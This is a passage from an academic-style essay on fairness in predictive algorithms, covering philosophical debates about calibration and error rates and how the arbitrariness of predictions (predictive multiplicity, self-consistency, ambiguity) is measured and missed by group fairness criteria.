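Fleisher argues that all the criteria, including calibration, are at most evidence about fairness. In one example, a city gives every house the maximum score for lead paint, because missing a poisoned house would be terrible and removing the paint is comparatively cheap. Black homeowners' houses are more likely to contain lead, so the same score corresponds to a higher risk for them, which violates calibration. Yet nobody has a complaint, because every house gets the work. A defender of calibration could answer that this score is a decision to treat every house rather than an estimate of risk. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, reaches a similar conclusion from ordinary hiring, where people don't always consider a lack of calibration unfair bias.

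Another of Fleisher's cases, taken from the philosopher Clinton Castro, concerns error rates. A court offers free anger-management counselling to defendants whom a tool rates as likely to commit violence. Men have a higher false positive rate than women, but a man who is wrongly rated as likely to commit violence has little reason to complain, because he gets free counselling. A gap in error rates that would be worrying if the rating led to jail may be harmless when the rating leads to help.

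Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, also treats error rates as evidence, but compares the ratio of false positive to false negative rates across groups. How many false positives to accept for each false negative is a moral choice. Airport screeners accept many false positives to avoid missing one terrorist, while the jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A court that used Blackstone's standard for white defendants and the airport's for Black defendants would be unfair. ProPublica's figures seem to show something like this, since the false positive rate was 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants but half the false negative rate for white defendants.

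Hellman explains why this appearance can mislead. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, a court with an unchanged standard of proof should release nearly all of them, and the ratio of people released to people convicted would be far above ten to one. The ratio depends on the evidence against the people in a group as well as on the court's standard. Similarly, in Hedden's example, the predictor uses the same threshold for everyone, but the ratio of false positive rate to false negative rate is 3 in room A and 1 in room B.

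Hellman treats unequal ratios as a reason to investigate the base rates behind them. Uneven policing may have distorted those rates, or they may be accurate but result from an earlier wrong. Hellman imagines a parole board that learns that inmates who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend. If the board keeps these inmates in prison for that reason, it adds a new harm to an old one, which Hellman calls compounding injustice.

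Unequal ratios are weak evidence of either problem, because different base rates tend to produce them no matter why the rates differ. Much of the reason for suspicion is the history of how the police and other institutions have treated Black Americans, which would justify checking the data even if the ratios were equal. Hellman's stronger point is that the ratios show how much mistakes in the data could harm one group, which makes checking more urgent.

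Babic and Johnson King (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, argue that fairness depends on how much a decision-maker cares about people in each group, rather than on outcomes. Thresholds can reveal how much the decision-maker cares. If a court flagged white defendants at a 50% risk but Black defendants at 25%, it would be treating a false alarm as only a third as bad as a miss when the defendant was Black. A Black defendant could resent that attitude whatever the error rates were. Babic and Johnson King treat unequal error ratios as prima facie evidence of unequal care, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

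Where an auditor can see the thresholds, they should be better evidence than the ratios, but they aren't conclusive. A developer who neglected to collect good data about one group could still apply the same threshold to everyone. Different thresholds can also be consistent with equal care. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness and holds that a decision-maker should weigh the harms of error equally for each group. If high bail does more damage to people in a poorer group, equal concern could justify a higher threshold for detaining them.

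Green and Hu, in a 2018 paper that the encyclopedia quotes, doubt that the impossibility results concern fairness. They say that calling an incompatibility between statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". The theorems show that a legislature would be demanding the impossible if it required all the criteria at once, but they show that fairness is impossible only with the further premise that fairness requires all of those criteria. Hedden's and Castro's examples both count against that premise. If the criteria are evidence about fairness, a tool can satisfy one and violate another without contradiction, just as two witnesses can point to different suspects.

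### Worse than others, or worse than one was due

The group criteria also cover only what Feinberg calls comparative complaints, which depend on how other people fared. They leave out non-comparative complaints, which depend only on what the person was due. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* illustrates the difference with a pie. How large a slice John is due normally depends on who else has a claim to the pie and how they should divide it. But if someone has already promised John the whole pie, he can complain about getting half without mentioning anyone else.

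Resolving one kind of complaint can create the other. Suppose several scholars deserve an honour equally but there are too few honours for all of them. Honouring some is unjust to the rest by comparison, while honouring nobody gives each of them less than they deserve. Equalizing error rates can have a similar effect. In the earlier example of groups A and B, the adjustment that removed the difference between the groups would also randomly flag about 12 people in group B who would never have reoffended. They could object without knowing how anyone in group A was treated.

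The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* separates the two subjects similarly. Its chapter *Relative notions of fairness* discusses objections to differences between groups, and an earlier chapter discusses why an individual might object to a decision-making scheme.

If everyone in a prison belonged to the same group, even a predictor that picked names at random would pass the group criteria, because there would be no second group to compare. The one exception is the part of calibration within groups that requires people with a score of *s* to have the outcome at rate *s*. Hedden describes this part as a condition of accuracy added to a condition of fairness. But it concerns the average among everyone with that score, and Emily's case shows how far one person's risk can be from that average.

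Hellman considers a non-comparative complaint about an exam that fails to distinguish well-prepared students from some less prepared ones. Any well-prepared student, male or female, could say that a better exam would have recognised their knowledge. Hellman doubts that anyone has a legal or moral right to the best available test. But the defendant on whom Cooper and colleagues' 100 models split evenly could complain of arbitrariness without claiming such a right, even if no better model was available.

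The encyclopedia's entry on justice calls justice the opposite of arbitrariness, but in the sense of applying rules consistently, which a trained classifier already does. Creel and Hellman deny that arbitrariness is a moral problem in itself. Hedden considers only unfairness to people based on their group and expressly sets aside cases in which someone is treated worse "for no reason at all", so the argument doesn't settle whether arbitrary predictions are unfair.

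## Where arbitrary predictions come from and how they are measured

Developers make many choices between collecting records and delivering a prediction, and they can justify only some of them. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) classify these choices as intentional, conventional or arbitrary. A developer makes an intentional choice to achieve a known effect. For example, Singh and Castillo ruled out negative weights in their models of reoffending in Catalonia, so that an inmate's progress in rehabilitation could never raise the risk score. A conventional choice follows habit or convenience, such as copying popular settings without checking that they suit the task. An arbitrary choice has an effect that nobody can predict, so the developer has to train several models to discover it. The standard example is the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random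 number generator.

Ganesh and colleagues accept that most real choices are a mixture. The division is still useful because it suggests how a developer could answer someone who objects. A prison could defend the ban on negative weights to an inmate who would have scored lower without it. It would have more trouble defending a setting copied from another project, and it could give no reason for choosing one random seed over another.

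### From records to a trained model

The training data depends partly on chance, because a county's records cover whichever defendants it happened to process. Cooper and colleagues use a method called bootstrapping to simulate the other groups of defendants the county might have processed. They draw people at random from the training data, allowing repeats, so that some people appear several times in the new dataset and others not at all. They train one model on each new dataset, usually 101 models in total.

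Cleaning the data also calls for judgement. Researchers have worked with versions of ProPublica's COMPAS records with 7,214, 6,167 and 5,380 people. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) produced the smallest version for *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* by dropping everyone with a missing entry. They also converted features such as age into yes-or-no categories. Other researchers could reasonably have filled in the missing entries or divided the ages differently.

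Singh and Castillo could identify reoffenders among people released between 2015 and 2018, but they could not yet confirm who had not reoffended, because that takes five years. They added the 1,958 known reoffenders to their training data and left the others out, which raised the share of reoffenders in the data from 44% to about 55%. They did this because models trained without those years were consistently less accurate.

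Training often adds randomness. A neural network, a model that passes its inputs through layers of adjustable weights, starts with random weights and then processes the training records in random order. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) explains that the starting weights have to be random for the network to learn complex patterns. But developers have no reason to prefer the random numbers that one seed produces over those from another.

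Developers can fix the random seed so that training gives the same model every time, but being repeatable does not justify the result. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports an experiment in which researchers kept every source of randomness fixed and changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows. The trained networks varied about as much as when the researchers changed the other sources of randomness.

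Some methods are less sensitive to the random seed. Logistic regression, for example, normally has a single best set of weights for a given dataset, so changing only the seed should make almost no difference. Cooper and colleagues' 100 models disagreed only because their training samples differed.

Developers also choose settings, known as hyperparameters, such as how far to adjust the weights at each step of training. Cooper's dissertation, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), which includes the study of the 100 models, compares three training algorithms on an image-recognition task. One of them, Adam, looked worse than the others with one range of settings and just as good with another. A developer who had tried only one range could have rejected or adopted Adam without realising that the result depended on the range. The time allowed for training can matter in the same way. Singh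 and Castillo gave their software four hours to search for the best model from each of ten seeds. It never finished in time, so they used the best model it had found.

Even an exhaustive search for the most accurate model may end in a tie. Marx and colleagues illustrate this with 100 people and two yes-or-no features. A person has the outcome if exactly one of the features is present. The developer uses linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. A linear classifier can get at most 75 people right, and four different classifiers reach that number.

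| Features present | People | Actual outcome | Model a | Model b | Model c | Model d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Second only | 25 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| First only | 25 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both | 25 | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Each of the four models is wrong about a different 25 people, so a developer who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer any of them, but the choice determines who gets the wrong prediction. A second criterion doesn't always break such ties. When Marx and colleagues looked for the COMPAS models with the smallest racial gap in accuracy, 102 models were still nearly equal in both overall accuracy and the size of that gap.

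### When the same model gives different answers

Unlike an ordinary classifier, a language model may give different answers to the same input even if nobody retrains it.

Rounding is one source of arbitrary predictions. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In BF16, a 16-bit format that many language models use, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 gives roughly 0.0043, and adding 1 to that rounds up to 1.0078. But adding 0.0016 to 1 rounds back down to 1, and so does then adding 0.0027. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, use these numbers to explain why a model's answers can change with the type of graphics chip, the number of chips and the number of requests they process together, all of which affect the order of the additions.

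Rounding matters most when two possible next words are almost equally probable. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" was slightly more probable, at 46.65% to 46.64%. Each word depends on the words before it, so the rest of the answer can then differ too. A logistic regression model adds up its features only once, and rounding could reverse its prediction only for someone whose score was almost exactly at the threshold.

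It is easy to wrongly blame hardware when a model's output differs between machines. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, confirmed that the same model, prompt and software can produce different text on different chips. But they traced some apparent hardware effects to a template that inserted the current date into the prompt, so runs on different days had different inputs.

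Many services also make language models choose words partly at random. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol assess 572 CVs seven times with identical instructions. Its verdict on whether a candidate fitted the job differed from its usual verdict on that CV only 1.7% of the time. Shortlists were much less stable. On average, about 18% of the five candidates with the highest mean scores for a job missed the top five in any one run. A candidate can lose a place because someone else's score went up, and coarse scores made ties at the cut-off common. For the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, the figures were 5.6% and 30%. Laya, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, gave the same results every time, but those results could still be arbitrary, because a retrained version might have ranked the candidates differently.

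Automated decisions can also depend on how a case is worded. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, told language models to rewrite consumers' complaints in different styles without changing the facts. Three automated systems then decided whether each consumer should get money. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. Some rewrites had changed important facts, but the instability remained among those that passed a check. Priest distinguishes this from predictive multiplicity because it concerns one fixed model. The person affected has much the same grievance in both cases, but instability in a fixed model is easier to expose because anyone with access can submit the same case in different words.

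### Who is most exposed

If someone's score is close to the threshold, a small change can move it to the other side. Suppose that retrained models give a defendant scores that average 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the scores follow a bell curve and the threshold is 0.5, about a third of the models will predict that the defendant won't reoffend. A defendant whose scores average 0.80 with the same spread will be above the threshold in practically every model. Singh and Castillo found this pattern in Catalonia. Their models gave very different weights to the same features, but the models' predictions differed mainly for inmates whose scores were close to the threshold.

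People who are unlike the training data are also exposed to arbitrary predictions because their scores vary more from one training sample to another. Suppose a classifier predicts whatever most people with the same features did. If 300 of 500 matching people reoffended, or three of five, the estimated risk is 60%, so the two predictions are equally far from the threshold. Almost any new sample of 500 similar people would give the same prediction, but a new sample of five would reverse it about 32% of the time.

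Most methods also learn from people who only partly match the person being predicted, which makes predictions for unusual people steadier but more dependent on how the method extrapolates. For neural networks, *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) suggests that differences between retrained models may be especially large for cases with rare features.

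### Which models count as competitors

A conflict between two models supports a complaint only if both were good enough to use. Researchers call the models that perform about equally well on a task the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of a crime. Let R(h) be the share of people whom model *h* misclassifies, let h₀ be the most accurate model of a chosen type, and let ε be a tolerance. The Rashomon set then contains every model of that type for which

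R(h) ≤ R(h₀) + ε

If the best model is wrong for 33% of people and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong for at most 34%. Marx and colleagues allow some tolerance because a model that does slightly worse on the training data may do better on new people. They recommend a tolerance large enough that the set probably includes the model that would perform best in use.

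Ganesh and colleagues extend the definition to models built from different data or by different methods. In their version, two models belong to the same set if the difference in their performance is within the tolerance. This rule doesn't always define a single set. With a tolerance of one percentage point, a model with a 31% error rate belongs in a set with one at 30% and in a set with one at 32%, but those two don't belong in the same set. Comparing every model with the best one avoids this problem.

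A Rashomon set also differs from the output of a learning process, which produces some models more often than others and may occasionally produce a bad one. The Rashomon set leaves out the bad models but counts all the others equally, even those that developers are unlikely to train.

### Disagreement, uncertainty and variance

An estimated risk of 60% expresses uncertainty about what a person will do, but it doesn't show whether other models would make the same prediction. In Hedden's example of the coins, any number of models could use a coin's label of 0.6 to predict heads. Because they would all agree, the prediction would not be arbitrary, even though heads was only slightly more likely than tails.

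Models can also disagree when nothing about the people is uncertain. In Marx and colleagues' table, the two features determine every outcome exactly, yet no person gets the same prediction from all four models. The disagreement comes from using linear classifiers, and a more flexible method could remove it.

Some formulas blur this distinction. Ganesh and colleagues define uncertainty as the entropy of the average predicted probabilities of all possible models, with each model weighted by how plausible the data make it. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when two outcomes are equally likely. They suggest measuring multiplicity the same way, using only the models in the Rashomon set, but that wouldn't measure disagreement. If every model in the set gave someone a 50% risk, the entropy would be at its maximum even though the models all agreed. Their alternative formula,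 the variance of the predictions across the Rashomon set, would correctly give zero.

In statistics, variance has the related meaning of how much a method's predictions change when its training data change. It is one of three sources of the method's error, along with noise, which no model could remove, and bias, which comes from how poorly the chosen kind of model fits. Ganesh and colleagues point out that this variance usually leaves out the effects of the developer's other choices, whereas predictive multiplicity can arise from any of them but concerns only models that perform well.

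### Self-consistency

Cooper and colleagues derived self-consistency from this kind of variance. Their formula for variance multiplies the disagreement between models by the costs of false positives and false negatives, so doubling both costs would double the variance without changing any predictions. Self-consistency omits the costs and measures only how often the models agree.

Suppose a developer trains *B* models, of which B₁ give a person a positive prediction and B₀ a negative one. There are B(B − 1) ways to pick one model and then a different one. In 2B₀B₁ of these, the two models disagree. The person's self-consistency is therefore

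1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

With 101 models, a split of 50 to 51 gives 1 − 5,100/10,100, or about 0.495. A split of 90 to 11 gives 1 − 1,980/10,100, or about 0.80.

| Split among 101 models | Share of models in the minority | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 101 to 0 | 0% | 1.000 |
| 96 to 5 | 5% | 0.905 |
| 90 to 11 | 11% | 0.804 |
| 81 to 20 | 20% | 0.679 |
| 51 to 50 | 50% | 0.495 |

The lowest self-consistency is about one half, because two models that each predicted by tossing a coin would still agree half the time. It can fall slightly below that because the formula never pairs a model with itself. A self-consistency of 0.80 means that 11% of the models would reverse the prediction, not 20%.

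The formula doesn't use the true label, so a court could calculate self-consistency for a defendant before anyone knows whether that person will reoffend. Errors in the training labels can still affect the result, because every model learns from those labels. Self-consistency also depends on the threshold. A defendant whose scores cluster around 0.5 will have low self-consistency if the threshold is 0.5 and high if it is 0.25.

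Accuracy limits how much models can disagree on average, because two models can make different predictions about a person only if exactly one of them is wrong. Singh and Castillo use this fact to prove that a large set of models with an average error rate of *e* must have an average self-consistency of at least approximately 1 − 2e(1 − e). If the average error rate is 30%, average self-consistency can't fall much below 0.58. Self-consistency is closest to this bound when the models spread their errors as evenly as possible across people. In practice, models tend to be wrong about the same people, so they agree more often than the bound requires.

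### The spread of a person's scores

Self-consistency ignores the size of the differences between scores. If officials see the score itself, they may treat someone with a risk of 0.55 differently from someone with a risk of 0.95, even though both are above the threshold. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, therefore calculate the standard deviation of a person's scores. If *m* models give the person scores f₁ to fₘ, with an average of f̄, the spread is

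s = √( Σ(fⱼ − f̄)² / (m − 1) )

If four models give one person scores of 0.48, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.52, the standard deviation is about 0.02. If they give another person scores of 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, it is about 0.13. With a threshold of 0.5, only the first person receives conflicting predictions, although the second person's scores vary about seven times as much. Judging whether a yes-or-no prediction is arbitrary therefore also requires knowing how far the scores are from the threshold, unless the standard deviation is very large. Long and colleagues give the example of a CV screener whose scores for one applicant have a standard deviation of 0.5, which means that some of the models must offer an interview and others must refuse it.

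*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) measures the range of scores that near-optimal models give the same person, and lets users decide how large a difference counts as a conflict. A single unusual model can widen this range.

### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx and colleagues proposed two measures for a whole population. Both compare a baseline model, h₀, with every other model in its Rashomon set. In the formulas, *n* is the number of people, and 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)] equals 1 if model *h* reverses the baseline's prediction for person *i* and 0 otherwise.

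Ambiguity = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxₕ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

Discrepancy = maxₕ (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

The formulas differ only in where they take the maximum. Ambiguity takes it separately for each person, which gives the share of people for whom at least one model conflicts. Discrepancy takes it once for the whole group, which gives the largest share of predictions that switching to any single model would reverse. In the example of the four tied models, ambiguity is 100%, because each person's prediction depends on which model the developer picks. Discrepancy is 50%, because replacing any model with another changes the predictions for 50 people.

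Accuracy also limits discrepancy, which can't exceed 2R(h₀) + ε because every reversed prediction is a mistake by one model or the other. Each of the four tied models misclassifies 25% of people and the tolerance is zero, so the limit is 50%, which their discrepancy reaches.

The results depend heavily on how researchers search for competing models. To calculate ambiguity, Marx and colleagues looked for the most accurate linear classifier that reversed each person's prediction. They counted the person if this classifier was accurate enough to belong to the Rashomon set. In one COMPAS dataset, with a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. When they instead trained 1,100 logistic regression models with different settings, the figures were only 10% and 7%. So training a pool of models can reveal multiplicity but can't rule it out.

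### Why ambiguity can look worse than self-consistency

A person counts fully toward ambiguity even if only one model disagrees with the others. Suppose a developer has 100 models, each of which is wrong about a different 1% of people. Everyone then receives a wrong prediction from exactly one model, so ambiguity is 100%. But the other 99 models all give that person the correct prediction, so everyone's self-consistency is 0.98.

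Singh and Castillo's results show a milder version of this contrast. At least one of their 78 models disagreed with the others about roughly 30% of inmates, but average self-consistency was 91%, partly because all the models agreed about the remaining inmates. Among the contested 30%, average self-consistency must have been about 70%, the level reached when slightly under one model in five disagrees with the majority. Some of these inmates had much less consistent predictions than others, but neither the 30% figure nor the 91% average shows how many.

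The measures also differ in how they respond to the number of models. Adding models to a pool can raise ambiguity but never lower it, whereas training more models only makes the estimate of self-consistency more precise. If one run in a thousand would reverse a person's prediction, a pool of 101 models has about a 10% chance of including such a run, and a pool of 5,000 almost certainly includes one, so the person will count towards ambiguity. The person's self-consistency would be about 0.998 in the long run.

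A larger tolerance likewise can't reduce ambiguity or discrepancy, because it only adds models to the set. It could raise or lower self-consistency, depending on whether the added models agree with those already in the set. Self-consistency as Cooper and colleagues define it involves no tolerance, but it depends on which choices the researchers vary. A defendant with a self-consistency of 1 across 101 redrawn samples might still have received the opposite prediction if the developer had cleaned the data differently.

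Ambiguity is the better measure for finding out whether any acceptable model would have given a different answer. But Marx and colleagues could build a model that reversed one defendant's prediction, was just as accurate as the baseline, and changed almost nobody else's prediction. The existence of such a model doesn't show that a developer would readily have produced it. Self-consistency comes closer to measuring that, provided the researchers vary the choices the developer really could have made differently.

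## Why parity and error rates do not detect arbitrariness

The group criteria are all calculated from how many people in each group a classifier flags and how many of its predictions are wrong. These counts don't show which people were flagged or misclassified, so two classifiers can have the same counts and still give many people opposite predictions.

### Two classifiers with the same counts

In the earlier example of groups A and B, the classifier misjudged 20 of the 100 people in group A and 8 of the 100 in group B. Suppose the developer retrains it on a new sample of records, and the second classifier makes the same number of each kind of mistake in each group, but about different people.

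| | Both flag | Only the first flags | Only the second flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, reoffended (50) | 30 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Group A, did not reoffend (50) | 0 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Group B, reoffended (20) | 12 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Group B, did not reoffend (80) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 72 |

Each classifier flags 40 of the 50 people in group A who reoffend (30 + 10) and 10 of the 50 who do not. Their totals also match in the other rows, so the two classifiers have the same selection rate, error rates, precision and accuracy in each group. An auditor using these measures would have to pass both or fail both.

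But the two classifiers give opposite predictions for 56 of the 200 people, or 28%. Of these 56, 28 never reoffend. A court that detained everyone its classifier flagged would jail 14 of those 28 people if it used one classifier, and the other 14 if it used the other.

The counts also don't show how the conflicting predictions are split between the groups. Of the 56 people with conflicting predictions, 40 are in group A and 16 are in group B. If the second classifier had repeated the first one's mistakes in group B and made new ones only in group A, the counts would be the same, but everyone with conflicting predictions would be in group A. Members of group A could then complain that only their group received arbitrary predictions, and the group criteria would not detect even this difference between groups.

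Hardt and colleagues call a criterion oblivious if it depends only on the joint distribution of outcomes, groups and predictions (or scores). With two groups and yes-or-no predictions, an auditor can calculate that distribution from the eight counts in the original two-group table. They were concerned that such criteria ignore which features a model uses. The criteria also can't detect arbitrariness, because whether two classifiers agree about a person depends on both of their predictions for that person. A new criterion calculated from the same eight counts wouldn't detect it, and neither would testing more classifiers if the auditor kept only the counts for each. In *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness*, Long, Hsu and colleagues make a similar distinction between equal accuracy, which an auditor can check one classifier at a time, and ambiguity, which is a property of a whole collection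 of classifiers.

As described earlier, the counts limit how much the classifiers can disagree. Each one makes 28 mistakes here, so they can disagree about at most 56 people. But this limit depends on the number of mistakes, whereas the group criteria only compare mistakes between groups. A classifier that was wrong about 40% of each group would satisfy overall accuracy equality, yet a second one with the same error rate could make the opposite prediction for 80% of people.

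Real classifiers rarely match each other exactly, but *Same Model, Different People* reports a close case. The researchers kept a language model's weights fixed and changed only the precision of the arithmetic. Among 204,204 simulated decisions about matters such as mortgages and hospital readmission, a less precise setting reversed 41 on one graphics chip and 39 on another. Only about 22 of the reversals were the same on both chips. The group-fairness verdicts that the researchers had planned to check stayed the same, except for one very close result when they weighted the records to represent the wider population.

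Those reversals affected only about two in every 10,000 decisions. A coarser 8-bit setup changed up to 4.1% of the model's decisions on the task of flagging patients likely to return to hospital. It altered some of the study's diagnostic verdicts, but none under the four-fifths rule, a US guideline for employers. Under that rule, selecting one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group is a sign of discrimination.

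A good audit result is even weaker evidence if the developer chose the model because it would pass. Ganesh and colleagues warn that a developer with many equally accurate models can search them for one that meets a fairness metric without respecting the principle behind it.

### How much fair models can disagree

Long and colleagues proved that perfect equality between groups puts no limit on ambiguity, the share of people who receive conflicting predictions from some pair of models. Take *m* models, each with an error rate of *e*. All of them can satisfy overall accuracy equality exactly while

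ambiguity = min(100%, m × e)

In the proof, each model is wrong about a different set of people. Suppose ten models each have an error rate of 10%, and each of two groups contains ten people who reoffend and ten who do not. The people in each set of ten are numbered from 1 to 10. Model 1 is wrong about everyone numbered 1, model 2 is wrong about everyone numbered 2, and so on. Each model is then wrong about 2 of the 20 people in each group. All 40 people get a wrong prediction from exactly one model and a right one from the other nine, so ambiguity is 10 × 10%, or 100%.

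These ten models satisfy the other criteria too. Each flags 10 of the 20 people in each group, with false positive and false negative rates of 10% and a precision of 90%. (The base rates are equal here, so the impossibility results don't apply.)

The result shows only what is possible. The proof lets a model be wrong about any set of people, while real models tend to misjudge the same people. Long and colleagues first stated the result for any dataset, but in *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness* they claim only that a suitable dataset exists. For equal accuracy, for instance, they assume that people with identical features had the same outcome, and that the group sizes share a common divisor large enough for each model to make exactly the same proportion of mistakes in every group.

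By this formula, 78 models could reach 100% ambiguity with an error rate of 1.3%, which is far lower than that of any tool for predicting reoffending. Yet Singh and Castillo's 78 models for Catalonia disagreed about only around 30% of inmates. In the example of the ten models, ambiguity is 100%, but everyone's self-consistency is 0.80.

### A coin that passes

A fair coin is about as arbitrary as a predictor can be, but it satisfies several of the criteria. Suppose a court tosses a coin for each defendant and flags those whose coins land heads. Like the lottery mentioned earlier, this procedure satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds. It also satisfies overall accuracy equality, because on average half of its predictions are right in each group.

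The coin fails predictive parity in the two-group example. Because it flags reoffenders and non-reoffenders at the same rate, the share of flagged people who reoffend equals the base rate, which is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. If the base rates were equal, the coin would also satisfy predictive parity and be just as arbitrary. Predictive parity also fails to detect less extreme cases of arbitrariness, since both of the classifiers that disagreed about 28% of people satisfy it.

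Individual fairness might seem better suited to the problem. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, object that a company could satisfy demographic parity by doing business with the "wrong" members of a protected group. They propose that similar people should have similar chances of each outcome:

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

Here *x* and *y* are two people, and d(x, y) measures how different they are for the task. Mx gives the probability of each outcome for *x*, and D is the distance between two such sets of probabilities. For a yes-or-no prediction, D can be the difference between the two people's chances of a positive prediction. If d(x, y) is 0.1 and one defendant has a 60% chance of being flagged, the other's chance must be between 50% and 70%. Dwork and colleagues consider deciding how different people are one of the most challenging parts of their proposal. They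 suggest that a regulator could impose a measure or a civil rights organisation could propose one, and that it should be open to public discussion.

The coin satisfies this condition too. Everyone has the same chance, so D is zero for every pair of people. Dwork and colleagues point out that giving everyone the same probabilities always satisfies the condition. In their framework, the developer chooses the classifier with the lowest loss among those that satisfy it. This would usually rule out the coin because its predictions are bad, even though it meets the fairness condition.

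The condition can even require random decisions. With a threshold of 0.5, an ordinary classifier always flags someone with a score of 0.51 and never flags someone with a score of 0.49. If d is the difference between their scores, the condition allows their chances of being flagged to differ by at most 0.02, but they differ by 1. A classifier that flagged each person with a probability equal to their score would satisfy the condition, but it would in effect toss a coin for anyone with a score of 0.5.

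Someone could instead apply the individual fairness condition to the whole learning process, so that a person's chance of a flag is the share of training runs that would flag them. In Cooper and colleagues' experiment, one of the two defendants had a 100% chance and the other had a 50% chance. The condition allows this only if the two defendants differ by at least 0.5. But if everyone similar to the second defendant also had a 50% chance, that defendant would have no grounds for complaint under the condition, because individual fairness, like the group criteria, covers only complaints about how someone is treated compared with others.

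### Calibrated scores that conflict

Calibration compares scores with outcomes, so two models can both be calibrated and still give the same person different scores. Suppose each racial group contains 200 defendants, and one model uses only the first of two features while the other uses only the second.

| Features present | People | Reoffend | Score from first model | Score from second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
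| Neither | 50 | 10 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| First only | 50 | 25 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Second only | 50 | 25 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Both | 50 | 40 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Each of the two models gives a score of 0.65 to 100 people, of whom 65 reoffend, and 0.35 to the other 100, of whom 35 reoffend. Both are therefore perfectly calibrated within each racial group, and with a threshold of 0.5 both predict correctly for 65% of people. Yet they make opposite predictions for the 100 people who have exactly one of the features.

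A more specific calibration test would reveal the conflict. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, draw on an observation by Roth and colleagues that when two models disagree substantially about a set of people, at least one of them is performing worse there than it could. Suppose one model scores everyone in the set at least 0.1 higher than the other does. Its average score is then at least 0.1 higher too, so the two averages cannot both equal the share of people in the set who reoffend, as calibration for that set would require. In the table, the models give people who have only the first feature scores of 0.65 and 0.35, but 50% of those people reoffend, so both models are miscalibrated for them.

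However, an auditor needs a second model to identify the people to examine in this test. Correcting the scores also might not make the predictions stable. A model that used both features would give everyone with exactly one of them a score of 0.5, which is the threshold, so a slightly different training sample could still put them on either side of it.

### How a fairness correction can add chance

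Long and colleagues show that requiring a model to be fair between groups can leave more room for disagreement among acceptable models, even though it reduces their number. In their example, a classifier makes a positive prediction for everyone above a threshold on a single feature. A threshold of 0 makes fewer mistakes than any other. At that threshold, the disparity between two groups is 0.15, measured as the average of the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates.

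Now suppose the developer must keep the disparity to 0.1 or less, which rules out a threshold of 0. The best remaining choices are two thresholds, one on each side of 0, that tie on both accuracy and disparity. Everyone between them gets a positive prediction from one classifier and a negative prediction from the other. The fairness requirement has replaced a single threshold that the developer had reason to prefer with two that the developer has no reason to choose between. Exact ties are probably rare in practice, but a near tie could have much the same effect if small changes in the training data changed which threshold was chosen.

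Other corrections use chance directly. In the two-group example, the method of Hardt and colleagues equalized the error rates at 20% by randomly reversing 4% of group B's flags and 16% of its other predictions. The method needs this randomness because it uses only each person's group and original prediction. Without chance, it could only keep group B's predictions, reverse them all, flag everyone or flag nobody, and none of these gives group B error rates of 20%.

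Before the correction, this classifier gave each person the same prediction every time. After it, two runs would disagree about 23 of the 100 people in group B, on average, and agree about everyone in group A. The 80 people in group B whom the classifier had originally cleared would each have a self-consistency of about 0.73. The method ignores their other features, so it would choose which of them to flag at random. The correction therefore removes a difference in error rates but makes predictions more arbitrary for group B than for group A.

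Not every group criterion requires randomness. Hardt and colleagues note that a developer who has scores can achieve equal opportunity, which equalizes only one of the error rates, by setting a separate fixed threshold for each group.

Developers may not notice that a correction is random. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports that results from ThresholdOptimizer, a correction tool in the fairness software Fairlearn, varied between otherwise identical runs, even though all three underlying classifiers used the same random seed. The results varied because ThresholdOptimizer chooses between thresholds partly at random and has a separate seed that nobody had set.

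A correction can also be arbitrary in the philosophers' sense of serving no purpose. Long and colleagues cite an earlier example with invented hiring data, where a model brought men's and women's hiring rates close together by using hair length, which was irrelevant to the job.

### Experiments with corrected models

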